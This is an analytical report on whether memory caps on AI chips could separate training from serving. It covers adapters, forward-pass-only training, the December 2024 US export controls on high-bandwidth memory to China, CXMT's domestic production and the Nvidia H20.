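Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with

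*W* + *γBA*,

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices and *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer states.

The next table applies this to Llama-3.1 8B, using Thinking Machines' parameter counts for ranks 1 and 256. It counts 2 bytes per frozen weight and 20 per trained weight, and excludes activations.

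| Use of the model | Trained parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Serving at 16 bits | None | 16 GB |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 3 million | 16.1 GB |
| Adapter, rank 16 | About 44 million | 16.9 GB |
| Adapter, rank 256 | 700 million | 30 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 160 GB |

The memory saving is just as large for DeepSeek-V3. Storing its frozen weights at 8 bits each and training an adapter 1% of the model's size, at DeepSeek's 14 bytes per parameter, takes about 765 GB.

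| HBM per chip | Fewest chips to serve V3 | Fewest chips to train an adapter | Fewest chips for full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 9 | 10 | 118 |
| 40 GB | 17 | 20 | 235 |
| 16 GB | 42 | 48 | 588 |

A cap would therefore raise the minimum hardware for adapter training by about the same factor as for serving. Activations are the main exception, because the backward pass must still pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that full fine-tuning of OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, took 12 times as much memory as inference, and that methods that train only a small part, such as adapters, still took 6 times as much. Checkpointing can remove most of the activations from memory. Adapters also reduce computation: by Thinking Machines' count, each training pass needs slightly more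 than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because the trainer doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights.

Adapters work particularly well with reinforcement learning. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this training, reports that optimizer states take up the most GPU memory when every parameter is trainable. With an adapter, the trainer keeps optimizer states only for the adapter's parameters, and it sends only the adapter to the generating chips after each update. Training and generation then both need little more memory than serving.

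### How closely adapters match full fine-tuning

In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning tests on math problems, which used models of about 8 billion parameters, adapters matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. One run had 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that gave the adapter 320,000 bits to learn, and a rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could also reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites similar results, including a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose reasoning improved substantially for about $9.

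LoRA matches full fine-tuning less closely than benchmark scores suggest. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. A higher rank gives LoRA more capacity, but *Structure Over Scale* reports that raising the rank past a threshold made reinforcement learning collapse irrecoverably at moderate batch sizes.

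When the training data consists of written examples, adapters do as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learn less efficiently once the dataset exceeds their capacity. Large batches also hurt their performance more than that of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank does not fix this. Both are serious drawbacks for pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens and very large batches. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux* lists pretraining as a use of adapters, but Thinking Machines describes wide agreement that they underperform in such settings. A single adapter can change an existing model a great deal, but training one on frozen random weights could not replace the training of a frontier model.

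### Estimating a gradient from forward passes

A developer can also train without a backward pass. The method of Malladi and colleagues, called MeZO, starts by adding a small random amount to every weight and measuring the model's error on a batch of data. It then subtracts the same amounts from the original weights and measures the error again. If the error was lower the second time, it moves the weights a little in the second direction. The gradient estimate is

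[*L*(*θ* + *εz*) − *L*(*θ* − *εz*)] ÷ 2*ε* × *z*,

where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the error, *z* for the random direction and *ε* for the size of the nudge. The fraction measures the slope of the error along *z*. Averaged over many random directions, the estimates point along the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the error, though any single one is very noisy.

The chip can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them, as in serving. It does not need to store the random numbers *z* either, because it can regenerate them from a short seed. According to *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model needs about 60 GB to train this way, compared with about 600 GB using Adam. MeZO trained a model of that size on one 80 GB A100, on which Adam could train at most a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

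Fine-tuning results were close to those of ordinary training but uneven. On OPT-13B, MeZO and its variants came within one percentage point of Adam or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks. On one of the others, a textual inference test called CB, they reached 69.6% against Adam's 83.9%. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps and Adam for 625, but MeZO's steps are much quicker, and it used half as many GPU-hours for the 30-billion-parameter model.

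The computation can run on the same chips as a public service. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, turned each forward pass into an ordinary inference request. A training step on a 14-billion-parameter model took 1.16% longer than the same inference work without training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, they mixed training and user requests in the same GPU batches, so no memory cap could have limited the training without also limiting the service.

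### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies extend the idea from one random direction to many. The developer creates a population of slightly altered models, scores each on a task, and moves the weights toward the alterations that scored best. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used populations of only 30 on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, Qwen-2.5-7B trained this way scored 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the best reinforcement learning result on the same model.

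Later tests of evolution strategies were less favorable. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that Qiu and colleagues' implementation scored 3 to 4 percentage points below GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and made models forget earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) notes that the forgetting result comes from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and repeats the explanation that evolution strategies make larger changes to more of the weights.

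*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a system that greatly reduces the computing resources needed for large populations by building each alteration from thin matrices, as in an adapter. It reached up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. Sarkar and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, and the model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 7% to 33%. They could not run GRPO on that model because Adam needed too much memory. RWKV-7 is a recurrent design without a growing KV cache, which left more memory for the population.

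### Forward passes alone do not scale to pretraining

Training from scratch is much harder because it has to set every weight, and the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of weights. Fine-tuning can be limited to a few useful directions. For *d* weights, the cosine of the angle between one estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(2 ÷ *πd*), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured values close to this formula, which gives 0.0009 for an adapter with 790,000 parameters and 0.00004 for a model with 350 million.

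Ma and colleagues then tried to pretrain a 355-million-parameter model using a method like MeZO. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, stalled near 8.5, compared with about 10.8 for random guessing. AdamW, a common form of Adam, reduced the loss to below 3.0 in the same number of steps.

Using more random directions reduces the noise but takes more compute. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, explain that the number of directions must grow in proportion to the model's size to keep the relative error steady. Each forward pass also takes more compute in a larger model, so the compute per update grows with the square of the model's size. They reduce the problem by splitting a model into parts that train independently. At about 150 GPU-hours, a model split into two parts reached a loss of 1.76 per byte of text, compared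 with 2.00 to 2.11 for an undivided model. But their models had only 8.44 million parameters. A dense model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would have 80,000 times as many, and by their rule each update would take about 6 billion times as much compute.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with EGGROLL, and it predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained with backpropagation. However, the transformer used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and EGGROLL needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours with its largest population.

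By contrast, *EA4LLM* (2025) reports that an evolution strategy steadily lowered the pretraining loss of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and used less than a quarter of the usual memory for those with 4 billion or more. A falling loss is weak evidence, however, since the model in Ma and colleagues' test also improved at first. In *Position*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue that forward-only methods are underexplored and could scale better by searching a small set of directions at a time, but they acknowledge that work on training from scratch has mostly used small networks. On current evidence, these methods can modify a large model but cannot produce a frontier model at a practical cost.

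Forward passes can still speed up ordinary pretraining. Ma and colleagues computed exact gradients on a training machine and used forward passes to estimate curvature, or how quickly the loss's slope changes for each weight. The optimizer can use even a noisy estimate to choose its step sizes. A 770-million-parameter model reached AdamW's loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5.

In principle, chips with only enough memory for serving could do the curvature work. That work took 8.5 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about an eighth of what ordinary training took. Ma and colleagues simulated the serving chips on a single eight-GPU server and assumed that sending them the weights would not be the bottleneck. A 16-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3's weights would be 1.3 TB, and the developer would have to send a new one about every 20 seconds unless it updated the curvature less often. Computing the exact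 gradients would still require chips that can together hold the training state.

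## The December 2024 US export controls on high-bandwidth memory

The caps considered so far are hypothetical, but a real restriction on HBM took effect in December 2024, when the United States largely cut off its sale to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricts who may buy HBM that is not yet attached to a processor, and it identifies HBM by bandwidth. It sets no limit on gigabytes per chip, so a Chinese company that already has the memory may put as much of it on a chip as it likes.

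### How the rule defines HBM

The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2, where

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimeters.

HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives a bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s for an HBM3E stack. The stack covers roughly 110 square millimeters, so its bandwidth density is about 11 GB/s per square millimeter. To fall outside the rule at the same bandwidth, it would have to cover 600 square millimeters. The calculation does not include capacity. HBM3E stacks hold 24 to 36 GB, and manufacturers add capacity by stacking more dies, so a 36 GB stack can have the same bandwidth density as a 24 GB one.

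BIS based the threshold on bandwidth density because a limit on bandwidth per stack would have been easy to avoid. Manufacturers could have sold smaller, slower stacks, and chip designers could have used more of them at little extra cost. The definition also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

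Ordinary memory is far below the rule's threshold for bandwidth per unit of area. A DDR5 die that supplies 8 GB/s would be exempt if it covered more than 4 square millimeters, and real dies are many times larger. The rule therefore still allows Chinese companies to buy the host memory that offloading depends on, although the 2026 price surge has made it expensive.

A second threshold, at 3.3, decides whether a seller can use a license exception:

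| Memory bandwidth density | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Outside the HBM control |
| Above 2 but below 3.3 | License required, unless the sale meets the terms of an exception |
| 3.3 or more | License required, and the HBM exception is not available |

*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter as the point where the country-wide control begins, but BIS sets that point at 2. CSIS is still right about the practical effect, because the exception allows some exports of HBM2, a generation that dates from 2016, and none of anything newer. An HBM2 stack that delivers 256 GB/s from about 92 square millimeters has a density of 2.8, which falls between the two thresholds.

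### Who needs a license

The license requirement covers China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also applies when companies based in those countries buy HBM elsewhere, so Huawei can't avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, but applies a presumption of approval when the HBM is for a foreign company's own operations in China.

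Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a rule limited to American exports would have achieved little. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of global HBM revenue, and the American company Micron had 18% (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). The US government claims authority over the Korean companies' sales through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with US technology, software or tools. Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment to make all their chips, according to CSIS.

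The license exception covers the less advanced HBM in the middle row of the table. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country. It must sell directly to the company that designed the chip the memory will go into, not to a distributor, and ship directly to the site that will package the memory with the chip. In general, the finished chip must not be powerful enough to need a license of its own. If the packaging site does not belong to a US or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks inside. If more than 1% are missing, the seller must stop dealing with that customer or site until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report to BIS within 60 days if it can't.

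A temporary general license lets companies from outside China keep using factories in China to assemble and test controlled products that customers elsewhere will use. BIS extended the license to HBM. Because some consumer electronics contain HBM, BIS also allowed products that contain it but are not themselves advanced computing items to go to any country. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the license expires on December 31, 2026. Its expiry would complicate manufacturing for multinational companies but change little for Huawei, which could never use it.

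### Memory packaged with a processor

The control does not cover HBM that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. It still covers HBM fixed to a chip that only manages access to the memory. BIS reasoned that its existing controls on finished chips were enough, since they already require licenses for powerful ones. Those controls are based mainly on processing performance, but in January 2026 BIS also made total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s a condition for case-by-case review of some finished chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

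HBM can therefore enter China legally on a finished chip whose processor is weak enough. This can matter greatly for serving, as with Nvidia's H20, which combined modest compute with a lot of memory.

Smugglers have reportedly also used the exclusion. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* described restricted HBM reaching China inside other packages soon after the ban, and The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported in November 2026 that the practice had begun to catch on. Its scale is unknown. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes TechRadar's criticism that the November report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

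### Why the United States restricted HBM

Chinese companies could design AI chips and have them made in China, but they still relied on imported HBM. BIS says it imposed the control to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". It expected advanced AI to help China's military modernize, support cyberattacks and surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

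The license requirement for HBM is the same whatever the buyer plans to compute, and BIS did not intend it to separate training from serving. BIS calls HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale". It mentions only training in one passage, which explains that BIS made HBM ineligible for two older license exceptions because buyers might divert it into products for training advanced models.

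The technical argument for the control applies at least as well to serving as to training. BIS says that a fast processor needs equally fast memory, or its full capabilities go unused. CSIS gives the example of processors that spend 90% of their time waiting for data. That fairly describes decode with small batches, but not training with large ones.

The same rule restricts equipment for making HBM. One new control covers machines that etch holes through silicon that are at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Manufacturers fill such holes with metal to connect the dies in a stack. Without this part of the rule, Chinese memory makers could have bought the machines and replaced imported HBM sooner.

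### The stockpile and the limit on chip production

The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with the HBM controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, more than half of the stockpile, in the month between the announcement and the start of the restrictions.

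Huawei's Ascend 910C uses about eight HBM stacks per chip. The table converts SemiAnalysis's estimates at that rate. It also includes SemiAnalysis's figure for how many 910Cs Huawei could make in a year with enough HBM, as reported in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*.

| | HBM stacks | Ascend 910C chips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stockpile | 13 million | 1.6 million |
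| Samsung's shipments in the last month | 7 million | About 875,000 |
| Forecast output of China's leading memory maker in 2026 | 2 million | 250,000–300,000 |
| Huawei's annual capacity for the processors | 6.4 million needed | 805,000 |

The stockpile could supply two years of production at full capacity, so the ban would have had little effect on the number of chips Huawei could make in 2025, unless other companies held much of the memory. SemiAnalysis expected the stacks to run out by the end of that year. After that, forecast Chinese HBM output would be enough for only about a third of the processors Huawei could make. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls HBM the bottleneck. The estimate of how many processors Huawei could make depended partly on another stockpile, of dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made before it stopped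 supplying Huawei, so it is not a reliable guide to later years.

These are estimates by outsiders, but two older figures also suggest stockpiling. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, written just after the announcement, reports that Chinese AI chips accounted for only about 1% of the world's HBM consumption in 2024, while China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue. If Samsung had a third of the market, as it did in 2026, its sales to China alone were 6% or 7% of the world total. Chinese companies were therefore probably buying several times as much HBM as they were putting into chips.

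Epoch AI also identifies HBM as the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and estimates that the company will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of HBM cannot explain all of that gap, because Huawei's chips are also slower. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip until at least 2030.

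### CXMT's attempt to replace the imports

China's best hope for a domestic supply of HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest DRAM maker. According to Wang, CXMT had only just begun mass-producing HBM2 by late 2024, which put it three generations, or six to eight years, behind the leaders. Wang attributed the lag more to underinvestment than to export controls, since CXMT had neglected HBM while the market was small.

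CXMT has since moved quickly to newer generations of HBM but has struggled to produce them in volume. It missed its target of launching HBM3 in the first half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. But The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that by August CXMT was making small quantities of the next generation, HBM3E. Less than two years earlier, Wang had predicted that the company would need six to eight years to match the advanced HBM of 2024.

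CXMT's HBM3E does not yet match the Korean product. According to Popa, sources told Reuters in October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and that CXMT's chips performed more like HBM3. At those yields, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each one it can sell. HardverFokusz.hu puts the yield at about 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, or 21% overall. If that is right, most of the loss comes from making the DRAM dies rather than stacking them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* had predicted that packaging would be the main risk. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* identifies a third possible obstacle, the base die at the bottom of the stack, which routes signals in and out.

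CXMT decided to make HBM3E despite low yields and planned limited production by the end of 2026. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing critical equipment. The choice is expensive because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, even before yield losses, and CXMT could sell ordinary DRAM at record prices instead. The company is also developing custom 3D DRAM to get around the restrictions, according to *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026).

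Huawei ships HBM under its own name but has not said who makes it. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on November 25 that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. That casts doubt on the forecast that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, and makes it hard to tell how much of Huawei's memory was made in China and how much came from the stockpile or from abroad.

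### Prices and supply in late 2026

By the fall of 2026 the shortage was raising prices. Huawei and three other Chinese companies, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September. Stan recounts that a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack of 24 to 36 GB, that is $111 to $167 per gigabyte, roughly six to eight times the $20 per gigabyte that Yuan and colleagues give for HBM, and a chip with eight stacks would need $32,000 worth of memory.

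The ban is only one cause of the year's rise in the unofficial Chinese price of HBM. DRAM prices rose steeply everywhere in 2026, and HBM was in short supply for American companies too. The unofficial Chinese price is still several times what other buyers pay, and that difference is a better measure of the ban's effect than the rise over the year. However, the Chinese price comes from one broker and may not represent what large companies pay.

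The November reports suggest that Huawei still depends on foreign memory. It has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and it has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If this is accurate, enough foreign HBM gets past the controls for Huawei to plan a product around it, but not enough for it to guarantee supply.

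The controls were hard to enforce from the start because, according to CSIS, BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars in exports and relies on companies to police their own sales. The US government expected US and allied companies, including the three large HBM makers, to obey the rule because they have much more to lose than Chinese companies, which it did not expect to comply inside China. Resellers and packaging firms further along the supply chain may be less cautious than the HBM makers.

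### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the controls consider HBM an unusually good target because three companies make nearly all of it, every advanced AI chip needs it, and it accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. CSIS argues that cutting off China's access completely would devastate the country's AI ambitions. The Decoder reports that Chinese negotiators have pressed in trade talks for looser HBM restrictions rather than for chipmaking machines or access to TSMC, which lends some weight to this view.

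Some critics accept the goal but think the government carried it out badly. The clearest example is the one-month grace period, when Samsung shipped enough HBM to supply Huawei's full production capacity for more than a year, at about eight stacks per chip. The packaging exclusion is harder to fix, because removing it would subject many low-risk finished chips to the same control as bare memory.

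Another objection is that the ban gives Chinese companies a reason to develop HBM and a guaranteed market for it. Wang expected the ban to push Chinese chip designers toward domestic memory and attract more investment, and concluded that export controls make progress slower and more expensive but don't stop it. Samsung also lost a fifth of its HBM revenue, money it could have spent on research. Experts cited in *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) disagree about whether CXMT's rising share price reflects a temporary shortage or a lasting shift toward Chinese chipmakers.

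Events so far fit Wang's prediction fairly well. CXMT reached HBM3E sooner than he expected, but two years after the ban it still could not supply Chinese chipmakers in volume. It is unclear how much of the delay comes from the equipment controls, since CXMT also started late.

### Training and serving during the shortage

A shortage that raises the price of every AI chip does not by itself affect training and serving differently. If chips account for 60% of the cost of both, a 20% to 50% increase in chip prices would make each 12% to 30% more expensive. The ban could affect one more than the other only if Chinese companies could reduce their HBM use more easily in one than in the other.

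The earlier cases suggest that companies could save more HBM in training than in serving. With 2 million stacks, Huawei could build 250,000 chips like the 910C, each with 128 GB of HBM, or 500,000 chips with half the stacks and 64 GB each. Even if the smaller memory made training take 1.3 times as much computing, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 at 40 GB, the 500,000 chips would do about 1.5 times as much training as the 250,000. They would do little more decoding, because the total memory bandwidth would be the same and more of the HBM would hold duplicate weights. Dividing the memory among more chips makes sense only if Huawei has processors to spare, and each extra chip also needs power and networking. Still, an HBM shortage could push a company toward training, although a selective cap is meant to limit training and leave serving alone.

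It is difficult to tell whether the shortage has moved chips between training and serving. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimate the number of memory stacks, the number of chips and total computing power, but an analyst would need to know how many chip-hours Chinese companies used for training and for serving before and after the stockpile ran down.

In December 2024, Wang wrote that Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and most other leading Chinese AI companies still trained their models on Nvidia chips they had bought before the restrictions. A shortage of Huawei chips would not have directly interrupted that training, but it could have mainly affected serving if the companies used Huawei chips for that. Huawei has since divided its products by workload, but not into training and serving chips, because it groups decode with training and gives prefill a separate chip.

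The clearest documented response to the controls is in model design. DeepSeek's developers shrank the KV cache in V4.1-Flash partly because HBM capacity was limited. Developers outside China have the same incentive while HBM is scarce, so the controls may have strengthened that incentive without creating it.

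## Nvidia's H20: little compute, much memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers in 2023. To stay within US export limits, it cut the chip's compute to about 15% of the H100's, but gave it more and faster memory than the H100 has. A memory cap does the reverse, limiting a chip's HBM but not its compute, so the H20 gives some idea of which kind of limit separates training from serving.

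### Designing chips around the thresholds

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded both a compute limit and a link speed limit of 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the H100's processor but slower links. Zhao and colleagues, who trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, report that link speed was cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed that route in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed and relying on two measures of compute:

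total processing performance (TPP) = trillion operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimeters.

A data-center chip then needed a license if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368. Its processor covers 814 square millimeters, which makes its density 2.9. The H20 therefore narrowly avoided the license requirement under both rules, neither of which limited memory.

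The table compares the H20 with related chips. The H20's memory figures come from Somala's ChinaTalk guest post *Ban the H20*, and the H200's specifications come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

| | H20 | H100 | H800 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 148 | 989 | 989 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
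| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Link speed inside a server | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Operations per byte needed to keep the processor busy | 37 | 295 | 295 | 206 |

The last row divides compute by memory bandwidth. The H20 has so little compute relative to its bandwidth that its processor stays busy on work that would leave an H100's processor mostly idle.

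### Training on H20s

Training is usually limited by compute, so the H20 does badly at it. An H100 training at a typical 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second is 2.7 times as fast as an H20 running at its theoretical peak. If both chips reached the same share of their peaks, the H100 would be 6.7 times as fast. The H20 would probably reach a higher share than the H100, because its processor would spend less time waiting for memory and other chips.

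DeepSeek's H800s each averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second while training V3, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. That is more than the H20's 8-bit peak of 296 trillion. A cluster of 2,048 H20s running at half their peak would need 131 days for the same training run, instead of 57. If they reached only about 17% of their peak, as the H800s did, the run would take more than a year.

The H20's extra memory would not help much. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would have needed 2.3 to 6.7 times as many chips, and each would have held only 0.7 to 2 GB of training state in its 96 GB of HBM.

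### When the H20 decodes faster

Memory bandwidth limits decode speed when there are few users, and an H20 reads its memory 1.19 times as fast as an H100. For a dense model, its advantage in reading the weights lasts until the batch reaches about 44 users. Beyond that, the H20's limited computing power makes it slower than the H100 at this part of the work, and at about 300 users the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

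This explains the common claim that the H20 is about 20% faster at serving. The claim goes back to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which put the H20 over 20% ahead of the H100 in language model inference. It predates the chip's mass production, so the figure was probably a projection from the chip's specifications. According to Somala, the H20 has 20% more peak tokens per second than the H100 and 25% less delay between tokens at small batch sizes. Bandwidth accounts for the first figure but would shorten the delay by only 16%, so the second must also depend on something else, perhaps the number of chips that share the model.

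Memory capacity matters as well as bandwidth. The next table gives upper limits for LLaMA-3 70B with 8-bit weights and 16-bit caches, calculated from the chips' peak speeds. The calculation excludes buffers and network delays.

| Setup | H20 tokens per second | H100 tokens per second | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, one user, short text | 57 | 48 | 1.2 |
| One chip, filled with conversations of 4,096 tokens | 795 | 295 | 2.7 |
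| Eight chips, filled with conversations of 4,096 tokens | 9,900 | 17,000 | 0.6 |
| Eight chips, filled with conversations of 32,768 tokens | 2,530 | 2,220 | 1.1 |

A single H20 has room for 19 of the shorter conversations after loading the weights, while an H100 has room for seven. With eight chips, memory is no longer scarce. The H20s can hold 520 short conversations, but they compute so slowly that the H100s pull ahead. The H20s lead again on long conversations because most of the time goes into reading caches, and in this model each byte of cache needs only about eight operations.

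DeepSeek's compressed caches change the result again, favoring the H100. V3 does about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads, but an H20 can do only 37 in the time it takes to read a byte. In theory, an H100 does this part of the work 5.4 times as fast. LMSYS's best result with V3, 2,785 tokens per second on each H100, required about a third more arithmetic per second than an H20 can do at its peak. Somala also notes that compressed attention favors leading chips for short and medium-length texts.

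Yet for a small operator, the H20 suits V3 and R1 well. A server with eight H20s has 768 GB of HBM, enough to hold either model's 8-bit weights and about 40 conversations of 32,768 tokens. The weights alone would not fit on eight 80 GB chips. Somala reports that ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered more H20s after DeepSeek released its models, and the H20's memory capacity may be one reason.

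In serving, the H20 is weakest at prefill, when the model reads the prompt. Prefill takes as much arithmetic per token as the forward pass in training, so an H100 can be up to 6.7 times as fast. An operator with both chips could use the H100s for prefill and the H20s for decode.

If an H20 and an H100 cost the same per hour, replacing H100s with H20s would multiply the cost of the V3 training run by 2.3 to 6.7. The cost of decoding with LLaMA-3 70B would be multiplied by 0.4 to 1.7, depending on the setup. A limit on compute therefore restricts training more than serving, as a memory cap is supposed to do, at least for services that spend most of their time on decode. For a service that processes long documents and writes short answers, prefill would bring the cost multiplier for serving closer to the one for training.

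The difference was large enough to affect the balance of computing power between countries. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s match about 150,000 H100s in compute but 1.2 million in memory bandwidth.

### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

The US government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that it would need a license to sell H20s to China. In a securities filing, Nvidia said the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The filing gives no numerical thresholds, but the H20 has 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the government also restricted AMD's MI308. Nvidia (2025) eventually recorded a charge of $4.5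 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments, about as much as its H20 sales that quarter.

The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer, and did not mention serving. Memory and link bandwidth also matter for scientific supercomputers, so the choice of those measures does not prove that officials had serving in mind. But the requirement covered a chip that the compute thresholds were deliberately set to allow, and that chip's main strength was decode.

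Nvidia reportedly considered a weaker H20. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China* describes a version with "drastically reduced" memory capacity, although the license requirement specified bandwidth. Capacity and bandwidth are hard to separate in practice because removing a stack of HBM reduces both.

In July 2025 the US government signaled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as Fortune (2025) reported. It approved limited quantities, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the chip, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, to China in return for a 25% fee to the government.

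The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Exporters still need a license, but BIS reviews applications for chips below two thresholds case by case instead of presuming denial.

| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth | Memory in the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 96 GB |
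| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | 141 GB |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s | 256 GB |
| Threshold | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s | None |

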